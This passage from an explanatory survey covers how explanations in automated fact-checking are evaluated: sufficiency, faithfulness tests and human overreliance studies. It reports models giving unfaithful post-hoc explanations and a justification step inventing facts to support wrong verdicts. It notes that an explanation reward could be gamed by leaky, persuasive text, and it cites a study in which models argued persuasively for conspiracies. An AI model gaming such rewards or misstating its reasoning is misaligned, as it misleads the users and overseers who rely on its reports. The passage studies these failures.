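LAS doesn't discard leaking explanations, which is sensible for fact-checking because a good refutation often leaks. "The album was released on 21 November 1975, not 21 December 1975" reveals the verdict, but it also gives the reason. But even a group with only a few explanations counts for half the score, which can make the result unstable. A high LAS score also doesn't show that an explanation is logically sufficient, because the observer sees the input too and an explanation can raise the score by helping to predict a wrong verdict.

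### Rewarding explanations that help another model

Si and colleagues used verdict recovery to train FaithLens. During reinforcement learning, an untrained "novice" model, Llama-3.1-8B, receives the document, the claim and FaithLens's explanation, and predicts the label. The explanation earns

$$R_{\text{exp}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the novice predicts the gold label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

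FaithLens gets separate rewards for its own verdict and for using the right format. Si and colleagues also filtered the examples used for initial training, keeping an explanation only if it made a model more confident in the correct label.

The explanation reward seems to help. Without it, GPT-4.1's average rating of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 84.7, and macro-F1 on the verdicts fell from 86.4 to 85.7. But those ratings don't show whether the reward made the explanations more complete.

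The reward's design gives little reason to expect that they did. The novice can find a missing fact in the document, so an explanation that skips a hop can still receive the full reward. An explanation can also receive the reward when the novice would have been right without it. Worst of all, an explanation consisting only of "The document supports this claim" may persuade the novice, and the paper's main text describes no control for such leakage.

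A stricter version could hide the document from the novice and reward only the improvement over what the novice predicts from the claim alone. It would also need to penalize explanations that reveal the label by themselves. With the document hidden, FaithLens could earn the reward by inventing a convincing fact, so the training would also need to check that explanations are grounded in the document.

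### Deleting one sentence at a time

A direct way to test for gaps is to remove part of a sufficient explanation and check whether the verdict still follows. The gold explanation for the Mayer claim has one sentence on Mayer and his first EP, one on the re-release by Columbia Records, and one on Columbia's owner.

| Text deleted | What the remaining text no longer establishes | Correct verdict from the remaining text |
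|---|---|---|
| Sentence on Mayer | Mayer is an American singer-songwriter | Not enough information |
| Sentence on the re-release | Columbia re-released the EP | Not enough information |
| Sentence on Columbia | Columbia is an American label owned by Sony | Not enough information |
| Only the part of the sentence on Mayer that names his first EP | Nothing, because the next sentence repeats it | Supported |

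Every sentence in the explanation is necessary for the verdict, though some phrases could be cut. A researcher could test whether a model detects the gaps by giving it the claim with each shortened text and comparing its verdicts with the last column. The missing re-release is probably the hardest gap to detect, because the remaining text matches the beginning and end of the claim almost word for word and lacks only the link between them. A model that was trained on information about Mayer's records might answer "supported" all four times.

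For a refuted claim, some deletions should leave the verdict unchanged. If the claim named Universal as the owner, deleting the sentence on Mayer would leave enough to refute it, assuming that no other label re-released the EP. A researcher therefore has to work out the correct verdict after each deletion.

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on the evidence for claims from FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC (a dataset based on Wikipedia edits). They chose claims that three small models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, had all labelled correctly. They then deleted from the evidence either a whole sentence or a phrase that the grammar didn't require, such as a date or an adverb. Annotators judged whether the remaining evidence was still enough.

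One claim in FEVER is that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. One evidence sentence identifies the band as Pink Floyd, and another gives its founding year as 1965. Without the second sentence, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

Annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000 cases where all three models had treated the shortened evidence as enough. The models did much worse when sentences were deleted from *HoVer* evidence, which annotators found insufficient in 156 of 200 cases, compared with 119 of 200 for FEVER. When phrases were deleted, annotators found the evidence insufficient in about 50 of 200 cases in each dataset. Because *HoVer* has only two labels, the models only had to stop answering "supported", without identifying the problem as missing information.

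These figures don't show how often the models miss a gap in general, because Atanasova and colleagues collected equal numbers of cases in which the models agreed that the evidence was enough, agreed that it wasn't, and disagreed. When all three models judged the evidence insufficient, annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. A confident verdict from all three, however, was only weak evidence that nothing was missing.

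The models detected 63% of the gaps left by deleted dates but only 21% of those left by deleted adverbs. For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. If the evidence shows only that he revised it, "heavily" has no support, but nearly all the other words still match the evidence.

Atanasova and colleagues then used deletion to create training examples. For each model, they kept the shortened evidence that the other two models classified as insufficient and gave it that label. They also added an irrelevant sentence to complete evidence, leaving the label unchanged, and used the irrelevant sentence alone as an example of insufficient evidence. This raised BERT's macro-F1 on the *HoVer* deletion test from 58.2 to 75.0. Its score on ordinary *HoVer* claims rose only from 80.8 to 81.9, so ordinary benchmark scores would have shown little of the improvement.

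*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes a study by Joren and colleagues in which even large models answered instead of abstaining when the evidence was insufficient. In the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition for fact-checking systems, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Scoring passages one at a time doesn't help because a missing hop is, as Qiu and colleagues point out, a property of the whole set of evidence.

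### Right answers with a hop missing

In September 2026, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested recent models for the same weakness in multi-hop question answering. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, removed the evidence for one hop at a time, and asked again. Let $I^+$ be the questions the model first got right and $H_i$ the hops of question $i$. Let $D_{ih}$ be 1 if the model still answers question $i$ correctly without the evidence for hop $h$, and 0 if it doesn't. Their *behavioral necessity rate* is

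$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i \in I^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih})$$

If every hop were necessary, deleting the evidence for any one of them would always make a correct answer wrong. Averaged across DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, this happened in 27.4% of deletions on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA, the source of the questions behind *HoVer*. Deleting the same amount of background text hardly changed accuracy, so the small effect came from losing relevant evidence.

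A model can answer a question without using a hop if it remembers the answer, finds the same fact elsewhere in the text, or follows a cue such as the only name of the right type. Tao and colleagues rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions to prevent this, replacing the entities with invented ones, splitting some facts across several statements, and adding complete chains that lead to wrong answers. The rate rose to 94.4%, and the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly.

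A smaller experiment with 73 questions tested some of these changes separately. New names and rewritten facts alone raised the average rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 93.0%. Adding the competing chains raised the rate to 91.3%. Memory probably explains much of the first increase, although the rewriting changed more than the names. The rate measures only whether an answer survives the deletion of a hop, not whether the model used that hop when the evidence was present.

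These results suggest that using a strong model for verdict recovery can make an incomplete explanation look sufficient. The model may already know the missing fact, such as who owns Columbia Records, and reach the right verdict anyway. With only two or three possible labels, it can also be right by luck. Replacing the names in both the claim and the explanation with invented ones would make the test stricter, though Tao and colleagues didn't try this on fact-checking.

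Verdict recovery can also fail when the explanation is complete. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents 967 multiple-choice questions that each combine four simpler ones, at least one of which requires mathematical reasoning. One question asks which political party was founded a certain number of years before 1968 in the home country of *Candida*'s author. To answer it, a model has to identify George Bernard Shaw and Ireland, calculate that there are 35 ways to choose three people from seven, and find the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968.

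Gu and colleagues also asked models the simpler questions separately, supplying the earlier answers where a question depended on them. Without writing out their reasoning, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 85% to 91% of the first three questions correctly, but only 66% to 68% of the last. When models got all four simpler questions right, they answered the combined question correctly only about 60% of the time. Letting them reason step by step raised this by about 22 percentage points. Researchers who use a model to test explanations should therefore let it reason before it predicts the verdict. Otherwise they may blame the explanation for the model's failure to combine the facts in it.

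## Testing whether an explanation reflects how the model decided

Nobody could judge the faithfulness of the output in the Berlin and John Mayer examples by reading it, because the output was the same whether or not it reflected how the model had decided. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model writes an explanation by the same process as its other output, without access to information about how it reached the verdict. Asking for an explanation can also change the verdict.

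Sometimes the cause of a label lies outside the model. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the system wrongly labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 18 of those cases, the model had reached a decisive verdict, but validation rules overturned it. An explanation citing incomplete evidence would be wrong about both the evidence and the source of the label.

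Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the input, the explanation or the model, and checking whether the verdict and explanation respond as they would if the explanation were faithful.

### Inserting words that change the verdict

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, proposed two such tests. Their counterfactual test has three steps:

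1. Record the model's verdict on an input.
2. Insert a word or short phrase, trying several candidates in several positions, and keep the insertions that change the verdict.
3. Read the explanation for the new verdict. If it contains none of the inserted words, count it as unfaithful.

The insertion is the only difference between the two inputs, so it must have played some part in the change.

One example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human-written explanations. The model is given a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument and has to decide whether "A tall person in a suit" follows. It predicts "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the test changes "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model predicts "contradiction". This verdict is sensible because the suit is black, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't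 mention the colour.

Atanasova and colleagues trained the small model T5-base in four ways on e-SNLI and two commonsense datasets, CoS-E and ComVE. In CoS-E the model answers multiple-choice questions, and in ComVE it picks which of two sentences contradicts common sense. Some of the inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs, and others came from a second model trained to find words that change the verdict. The table gives the range across the four ways of training.

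| Dataset | Inputs with a changed verdict (%) | Unfaithful explanations among these (%) | Unfaithful explanations among all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67 | 49–58 | 31–37 |
| CoS-E | 57–67 | 82–88 | 49–59 |
| ComVE | 58–63 | 74–84 | 43–52 |

The last column is the product of the other two, so it depends on how many words the researchers try. Trying more words will change more verdicts, and a model whose verdict never changes will get the best possible score, 0%, whatever its explanations say. Atanasova and colleagues therefore warn against reading these figures as the overall share of unfaithful explanations.

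In four of the six comparisons, models that wrote an explanation to fit a given label did better than models that wrote it without seeing the label, although one might expect the opposite.

The test can also misjudge individual explanations. An inserted word may make the model rely on a different part of the input, and an explanation that names that part could be faithful without mentioning the inserted word. But a model that copies the claim into its explanation will always mention the inserted word. Many fact-checking explanations restate the claim, so they could pass without giving any reason.

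### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Their other test, input reconstruction, builds a new input from the stated reasons and has the model judge it. If the verdict changes, the reasons weren't enough for the model to reach its original verdict, and the explanation counts as unfaithful. This resembles verdict recovery, but the original model makes the second prediction, which is compared with its own first verdict, whether or not that verdict was correct.

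Explanations in e-SNLI often follow templates, so a program can extract the two statements they compare. In one case, the model answered that a description of people talking outside a building didn't imply that they were having a chat before going in to work. Its explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The program turned this into the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". Given this pair, the model answered that the second statement follows from the first, which contradicts its explanation.

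For ComVE, the explanation replaces the sensible sentence in the pair. One model correctly rejected "Monkeys have long necks" and gave the reason "Monkeys have short necks". When it then had to choose between those two sentences, it rejected the one about short necks.

The test found unfaithful explanations for 7.7% to 9.7% of e-SNLI inputs and 22.7% to 40.3% of ComVE inputs. Much of this gap arises because the program could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI inputs, compared with all of the ComVE inputs. Among the e-SNLI inputs it did rebuild, 17% to 24% of explanations were unfaithful.

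In fact-checking, a simpler version of the test could replace the evidence with the explanation. But a model that answers "supported" whenever a claim contains no negation would pass this test, just as it gets a perfect sufficiency score. The counterfactual test could expose this model only if the search inserted a negation and the explanation didn't mention it.

### Comparing what drives the verdict and the explanation

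Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compare the parts of the input that influence the verdict with those that influence the explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the model's answer when it sees only the input tokens in the set $S$. With $N$ tokens in total, the contribution of token $j$ is

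$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in probability from adding the token, over all the orders in which tokens could be added. The number of subsets grows exponentially with $N$, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate it from a sample. They divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute values, do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results. CC-SHAP is then the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions:

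$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\big(\mathbf{c}^{\text{verdict}}, \mathbf{c}^{\text{explanation}}\big)$$

Suppose only three words in the Mayer claim matter: "American", "re-released" and "Sony". If their contributions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the verdict but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation, the score is 0.31. A score of 1 would mean that both depend on the input in the same proportions. The measure has trouble with the negation shortcut because it assigns contributions only to tokens in the claim, and the shortcut can depend on the absence of a negation word.

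Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Several of these tests change the model's chain of thought instead of its input. The table shows how often two of the models passed each earlier test on e-SNLI.

| Change | Passes if | Llama 2 7B (%) | GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words into the input | The explanation mentions any insertion that changes the answer | 65 | 58 |
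| Suggest an answer in the prompt | The answer stays the same, or the chain mentions the suggestion | 1 | 100 |
| Cut the chain short | The answer changes | 53 | 0 |
| Replace the chain with dots | The answer changes | 57 | 0 |
| Put a mistake in the chain | The answer changes | 58 | 0 |
| Reword the start of the chain | The answer stays the same | 47 | 100 |

GPT-2's answers hardly respond to these changes, so it passes every chain-of-thought test that counts a stable answer as faithful and fails every one that counts a changed answer as faithful. Llama 2 7B is less extreme, but its results still range from almost never faithful to faithful about two thirds of the time, depending on the test.

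### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, shows whether an explanation reflects how the model decided. The tests compare a model's outputs in related situations, so they measure whether it is *self-consistent*. A model could pass every test even if its answers and explanations came from separate internal processes that happened to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and conclude that nobody can establish faithfulness without examining the model's internal workings.

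For a model that behaves predictably, the tests still seem able to catch unfaithful explanations, even if they can't certify faithful ones. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass both of their tests and still give unfaithful explanations.

It is harder to defend for large language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and that even removing a comma can alter a prediction. Suppose a model changes its verdict on 5% of reruns without any edit. The counterfactual test tries four candidates at each of four positions. If those 16 attempts are independent, at least one verdict would change by chance for about 56% of inputs ($1 - 0.95^{16}$), and each change would be wrongly attributed to the inserted word. Researchers who use sampled outputs should therefore also measure how often the verdict changes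 when they insert nothing.

A stronger reply is to intervene on the model itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe two examples. In a 2025 paper, Tutek and colleagues trained a model to forget the knowledge in one step of its chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed. If $y$ is the original answer, $y^{(i)}$ the answer after the model has forgotten step $i$, and $T$ the number of steps, a graded version of the score is

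$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[y \neq y^{(i)}\big]$$

Zaman and Srivastava, also in 2025, edited models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning chains, then checked whether the usual metrics scored the faithful ones higher. Unlike the other experiments, theirs could test the metrics against a known answer about which chains were faithful.

The forgetting test is limited too, because it covers only knowledge that the chain states. It would also be awkward to use in fact-checking, because a model made to forget who owns Columbia Records could still get the answer from the article. Its verdict might then stay the same even if the explanation were faithful.

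### How far the metrics disagree

Sun and colleagues tested whether training a model to improve on one metric also improves its scores on others. They had three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of thought for each question, scored the chains with a chosen metric, and trained the models to favour the highest-scoring ones. They then scored the trained models on six metrics: CC-SHAP, the forgetting test and four that alter the chain.

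If the four chain-altering metrics measured one property, training on any of them should usually improve scores on the others. It did in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Training models to respond to inserted mistakes made them less stable under rewording in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because the rewording test rewards stability while the others reward sensitivity, the same conflict seen in GPT-2's scores.

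Training on the forgetting test improved the other metrics more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. This makes it a better training target, but the improvements were small. The stronger of two training methods raised scores by an average of 0.02, on metrics that mostly range from −1 to 1. Agreement between metrics doesn't prove that any of them is right, and Sun and colleagues don't claim to have validated them.

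Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness metrics to choose which of a model's own explanations to include as examples in its prompts. The metrics often disagreed substantially, so the choice of metric affected which explanations were selected and how much they helped.

### A verdict that comes before its justification

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) uses fact-checking data. It studies LLaDA-8B, a *masked diffusion model*. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA-8B starts with a row of blanks and fills them one at a time, beginning where its prediction has the highest confidence. Each prediction can use the text on both sides of the blank. Researchers can see when the model settles on a verdict, or fix part of the output and have the model fill in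 the rest.

Devasier asked LLaDA-8B to write a justification and a verdict of supported or refuted for claims from AVeriTeC, given their gold evidence. The model's accuracy was 86.2% with the verdict placed first and 89.0% with the justification placed first. In both cases, it filled in the verdict within the first few steps, when most of the justification was still blank.

Devasier then kept the verdict blank until the model had filled in a set share of the 64-token output. Accuracy was 86.6% with a 25% delay, 79.2% with 50%, 73.8% with 75% and 71.9% with 90%. The first quarter is mostly formatting, which probably explains why the shortest delay did not reduce accuracy. With longer delays, the model often favoured the right verdict early on, then switched to a wrong one as it filled in more of the justification. Devasier calls this "refinement drift".

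Results by label from a later experiment imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted, so a system that always answered "refuted" would have roughly matched the lowest figure.

In another experiment, Devasier tested whether LLaDA-8B would justify a wrong verdict by holding that verdict in place while the model filled in the justification. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, classified the results. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the wrong verdict and supported the right one. The other 56% did not contradict it; 37% of all justifications contained logical errors, 13% invented facts, and 6% had other faults. This is direct evidence of the risk in asking for an explanation after the verdict, though the percentages depend on an LLM judge.

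Devasier next gave the model these corrupted justifications, with words such as "true" and "refuted" masked, and had it fill in only the verdict. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the model was given AVeriTeC's gold justifications. In one failure, the claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence contained no dates, but the corrupted justification gave the date as 26 September, and the model answered "refuted".

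The effect was much stronger for true claims. The model was right only 17.2% of the time when the justification argued against a true claim, but 73.4% of the time when it argued for a false one. Devasier suggests that refutations still contain revealing words such as "hoax" after masking, and that the model tends by default to label a claim under scrutiny as false. Label leakage may therefore explain some of the model's dependence on the justification, and could also explain some of the 97.1%.

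The findings that the verdict comes first and that it depends on the justification are compatible, because they describe different situations. Let $x$ be the claim and evidence, $y$ the verdict and $e$ the justification. In an ordinary run, the model chooses $y$ from something close to $p(y \mid x)$, because $e$ is still mostly blank. When Devasier fixes the justification first, the model chooses from $p(y \mid x, e)$, and a different $e$ can produce a different $y$. Delaying the verdict gradually moves the model from the first situation to the second. While the verdict is blank, each new word of the justification can change the verdict's probabilities, so an error there can overturn a good first judgement.

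The 97.1% result therefore shows that a justification *can* determine the verdict, but not that it did so in ordinary runs, where the model had largely decided before writing the justification. The justification could still be faithful if it cited the evidence that drove the early verdict, but Devasier didn't test whether it did.

These results come from single runs of one 8-billion-parameter model, with gold evidence, two labels and very short justifications. A system that has to find its own evidence or follow a chain of articles may need its intermediate text much more. Left-to-right models may also behave differently.

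### Explanations built from measured influences

Two methods in Sun's thesis measure what influenced a model and use the results to guide the explanation. One is CLUE, which Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, designed to explain why a model is unsure of its verdict. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three labels:

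$$u(X) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid X)\,\log P(y \mid X)$$

When a model gives the labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.86 using natural logarithms, compared with 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

CLUE then looks for pairs of phrases that link the claim to a passage, or one passage to another. It uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other, from the part of the model's final layer that matters most to the answer. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked tokens into phrases, and GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three highest-scoring pairs go into a prompt that asks the model to explain how they affect its confidence. A second version also reduces the model's attention to everything outside those phrases while it writes.

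Sun and colleagues adapted the counterfactual test to evaluate the explanations. They inserted random words and calculated the correlation between how much each word changed the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, and whether the explanation mentioned the word. This method accounts for small shifts in uncertainty as well as changed verdicts. They tested three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, and DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking.

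| Method | Correlation on HealthVer | Correlation on DRUID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −0.105 to −0.028 | −0.130 to −0.080 |
| CLUE | 0.005 to 0.007 | 0.014 to 0.089 |
| CLUE with steering | 0.020 to 0.033 | 0.098 to 0.102 |

CLUE improved the score for every model, and raters also preferred its explanations, but a correlation of 0.102 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The explanations also often omitted the measured influences, and even the best mentioned only 44% of the phrase pairs in the prompt. Because GPT-4o identifies which phrases conflict, part of the explanation may reflect GPT-4o's interpretation rather than that of the model being explained.

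CLUE's three relation labels would not suit a multi-hop claim very well, because none of them covers two articles linked by a bridge entity. For example, the articles on *Inside Wants Out* and Columbia Records matter together because they share such an entity, but they neither agree nor disagree about anything important.

The other method, G-Tex, builds the measured influences into the model. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, first trained a model only to predict labels and used its attention weights to find important words, word pairs or phrase pairs. They turned these into a graph, added a layer that passes information along its links, and trained the extended model to produce a label and an explanation together. Because the important words and pairs come from the earlier version of the model, the final version may not rely on the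 same ones.

Yuan and colleagues ran the counterfactual test with random adjectives on T5-large and BART-large. The table compares ordinary training with the best version of G-Tex in two settings. The share of changed verdicts is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and dataset | Training | Changed verdicts (%) | Unfaithful among these (%) | Unfaithful among all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
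| T5, e-SNLI | Ordinary | 37 | 47.7 | 17.7 |
| T5, e-SNLI | G-Tex | 30 | 33.3 | 10.1 |
| BART, ComVE | Ordinary | 77 | 91.1 | 70.5 |
| BART, ComVE | G-Tex | 66 | 87.9 | 58.3 |

The paper's headline result is the drop of about 12 points in the last two rows. Most of that drop comes from BART changing its verdict less often. When BART did change its verdict, its explanation still failed to mention the inserted word almost nine times out of ten. The smaller overall drop for T5 on e-SNLI is better evidence for the method, because T5's explanations mentioned the inserted words more often.

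### Tracing a verdict to pieces of evidence

For a multi-hop claim, it is often more useful to know which passages influenced the verdict than which words did. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, set out a protocol for measuring this. They keep the claim fixed, give the fact-checking model many different subsets of the evidence, and record its predictions. LIME or Shapley values then assign a contribution $\phi(s_i)$ to each piece of evidence $s_i$, so that

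$$\text{prediction} \approx \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi(s_i)$$

The remainder, $\phi_0$, is the part of the prediction that no piece of evidence accounts for. It may come from the wording of the claim or from a general bias toward one label.

Bussotti and colleagues compared five fact-checking models on four datasets and ran this analysis on three of the models: RoBERTa, Llama 3.1 70B, and a small model called GFCE. On the two-label version of FEVEROUS, RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts came mostly from useful evidence. Its "supported" verdicts typically depended little on any piece of evidence, and only $\phi_0$ was clearly different from zero. RoBERTa may have been answering "supported" whenever it found nothing to refute the claim. If so, an explanation that cited supporting passages for such a verdict would be unfaithful, even if the passages did establish the claim.

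On AVeriTeC, $\phi_0$ was the main influence on all of RoBERTa's verdicts. Both small models also sometimes switched to "not enough information" because of a single piece of evidence, which is a strange reason to choose that label. Llama seemed to use the evidence more evenly, but it takes a lot of compute to run, so the analysis used only 100 samples per claim, compared with 500 for the others.

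The protocol also tests whether the contributions can separate useful evidence from irrelevant passages. For GFCE, they did this better than the model's own explanation component in 13 of 15 comparisons. This test measures faithfulness only indirectly, because a faithful method should give an irrelevant passage a high score if the model relies on it, and the benchmark would count that score as an error.

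Scores for individual passages are also easy to misread when a claim has several hops. If a model answers "supported" only when it has all three articles for the Mayer claim, each article has a Shapley value of one third. If it instead needs the article on Columbia Records and either of two articles that report the re-release, the Columbia article gets two thirds and the other two get one sixth each. Those two score low because either can replace the other, not because the re-release is unimportant.

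Of the datasets used in these experiments, FEVEROUS comes closest to multi-hop claims. HealthVer and DRUID provide several passages per claim, but neither was built to require a chain of reasoning. None of the tests of free-text explanations described here used *HoVer* or *EX-FEVER*. CURE's developers did hide parts of the input on *HoVer*, but they did so to test highlights.

They could be adapted fairly easily. A researcher could change Sony to Universal in the article on Columbia Records and leave the other two articles unchanged. If the model relies on that hop, its verdict on the Mayer claim should change, and a faithful explanation should give Universal's ownership as the reason. If the verdict stays the same, any explanation that still cites the article for Sony's ownership is no longer grounded, and the original explanation probably wasn't faithful about that hop.

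## Whether explanations help people judge a verdict

An explanation can do well on all of these tests and still not help readers spot a wrong verdict. Researchers test whether it helps by showing people a mix of right and wrong verdicts, with and without explanations, and counting how often they accept each kind. Accepting wrong verdicts is usually called *overreliance*.

Let $a_R$ be the share of right verdicts that people accept, $a_W$ the share of wrong verdicts they accept, and $q$ the share of the system's verdicts that are right. Then

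$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W), \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a_R + (1-a_W)}{2}$$

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and its explanations raise the share of verdicts people accept by 10 percentage points, for right and wrong verdicts alike. People's accuracy rises by 8 points, but their balanced accuracy stays the same because they are no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

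### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people each judge 20 claims as true or false. (This is not the Si who led FaithLens or SaGP.) The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset from a game in which players used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool each other. One group saw only the claims. Each other group also saw either ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a short explanation from GPT-3.5, both, or two GPT-3.5 texts, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5 worked from the same ten paragraphs, and its short explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

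People were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the paragraphs and 59% with neither. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. But the results differ when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5's explanation gave the right verdict. The last column is the average of the other two.

| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right (%) | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
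|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 | 55.0 |
| Paragraphs | 79 | 54 | 66.5 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 | 61.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87 | 43 | 65.0 |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73 | 56 | 64.5 |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people judged claims less accurately with its explanations than with no help. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with paragraphs as with explanations, but that result depends on how often GPT-3.5 was right. Compared with paragraphs, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points on the claims GPT-3.5 got right and lowered it by 19 points on those it got wrong, so explanations help more than paragraphs whenever the system is right more than about 70% of the time. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would reach about 84% accuracy with explanations and 78% with paragraphs, though with explanations they would still accept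 nearly two thirds of the system's errors.

These estimates are rough. Each group had only 16 people, and each person saw about four claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

When people with only the explanation did catch an error, the most common reason, accounting for 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one claim correctly stated that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, but its explanation said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

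Showing people arguments both for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but they then had to choose between two fluent arguments. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. GPT-3.5 repeated the wrong rank when arguing for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it, and some people believed the supporting argument.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 can also argue persuasively for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue either for or against it. Across several frontier models, arguments against the conspiracy had no consistent advantage over arguments for it, and people rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. Later corrections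 reversed the effect. Because these models were told to persuade, the study shows that fluent text can mislead people but doesn't measure how often a fact-checker would do so by mistake.

### Evidence within reach

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, had a more encouraging result. Its 208 participants were not professional fact-checkers. Each saw eight claims, each with a predicted verdict, a certainty score and two short evidence documents they could click to open. They had up to five minutes per claim to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". Four of the predictions were right and four were wrong, and two in each group had a certainty above 50%.

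The predictions came from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. One group read explanations of why the model reached its verdict. Another read explanations of the model's uncertainty, which CLUE produced from conflicts and agreements in the text. The third read explanations that only restated the verdict and the certainty score.

| Measure (%) | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
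|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right predictions | 71.4 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 32.1 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Difference between these | 39.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55 | 57 | 83 |
| Reported using the evidence | 64.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Reported using the explanation | 59.5 | 61.4 | 34.4 |

Across all groups, people accepted 73.4% of the right predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they accepted a prediction ($p = 0.164$), but the sample was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects reliably, so the study could have missed a smaller one. With verdict explanations, people accepted 3 to 4 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong predictions than with no explanation. This would be consistent with explanations persuading people without improving their judgment, though the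 difference could easily be chance.

People reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. The explanation came next at 51.8%, followed by the verdict at 41.1%, the certainty score at 31.0% and their own knowledge at 20.3%. Far fewer people opened all the evidence when they had an explanation, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the checking.

Even so, all but three of the 208 opened at least some evidence. In a 2025 question-answering study by Sunnie Kim and others, which Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Those sources were links to outside pages, whereas Warren and colleagues put the evidence text in the same window.

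### What eight claims can show

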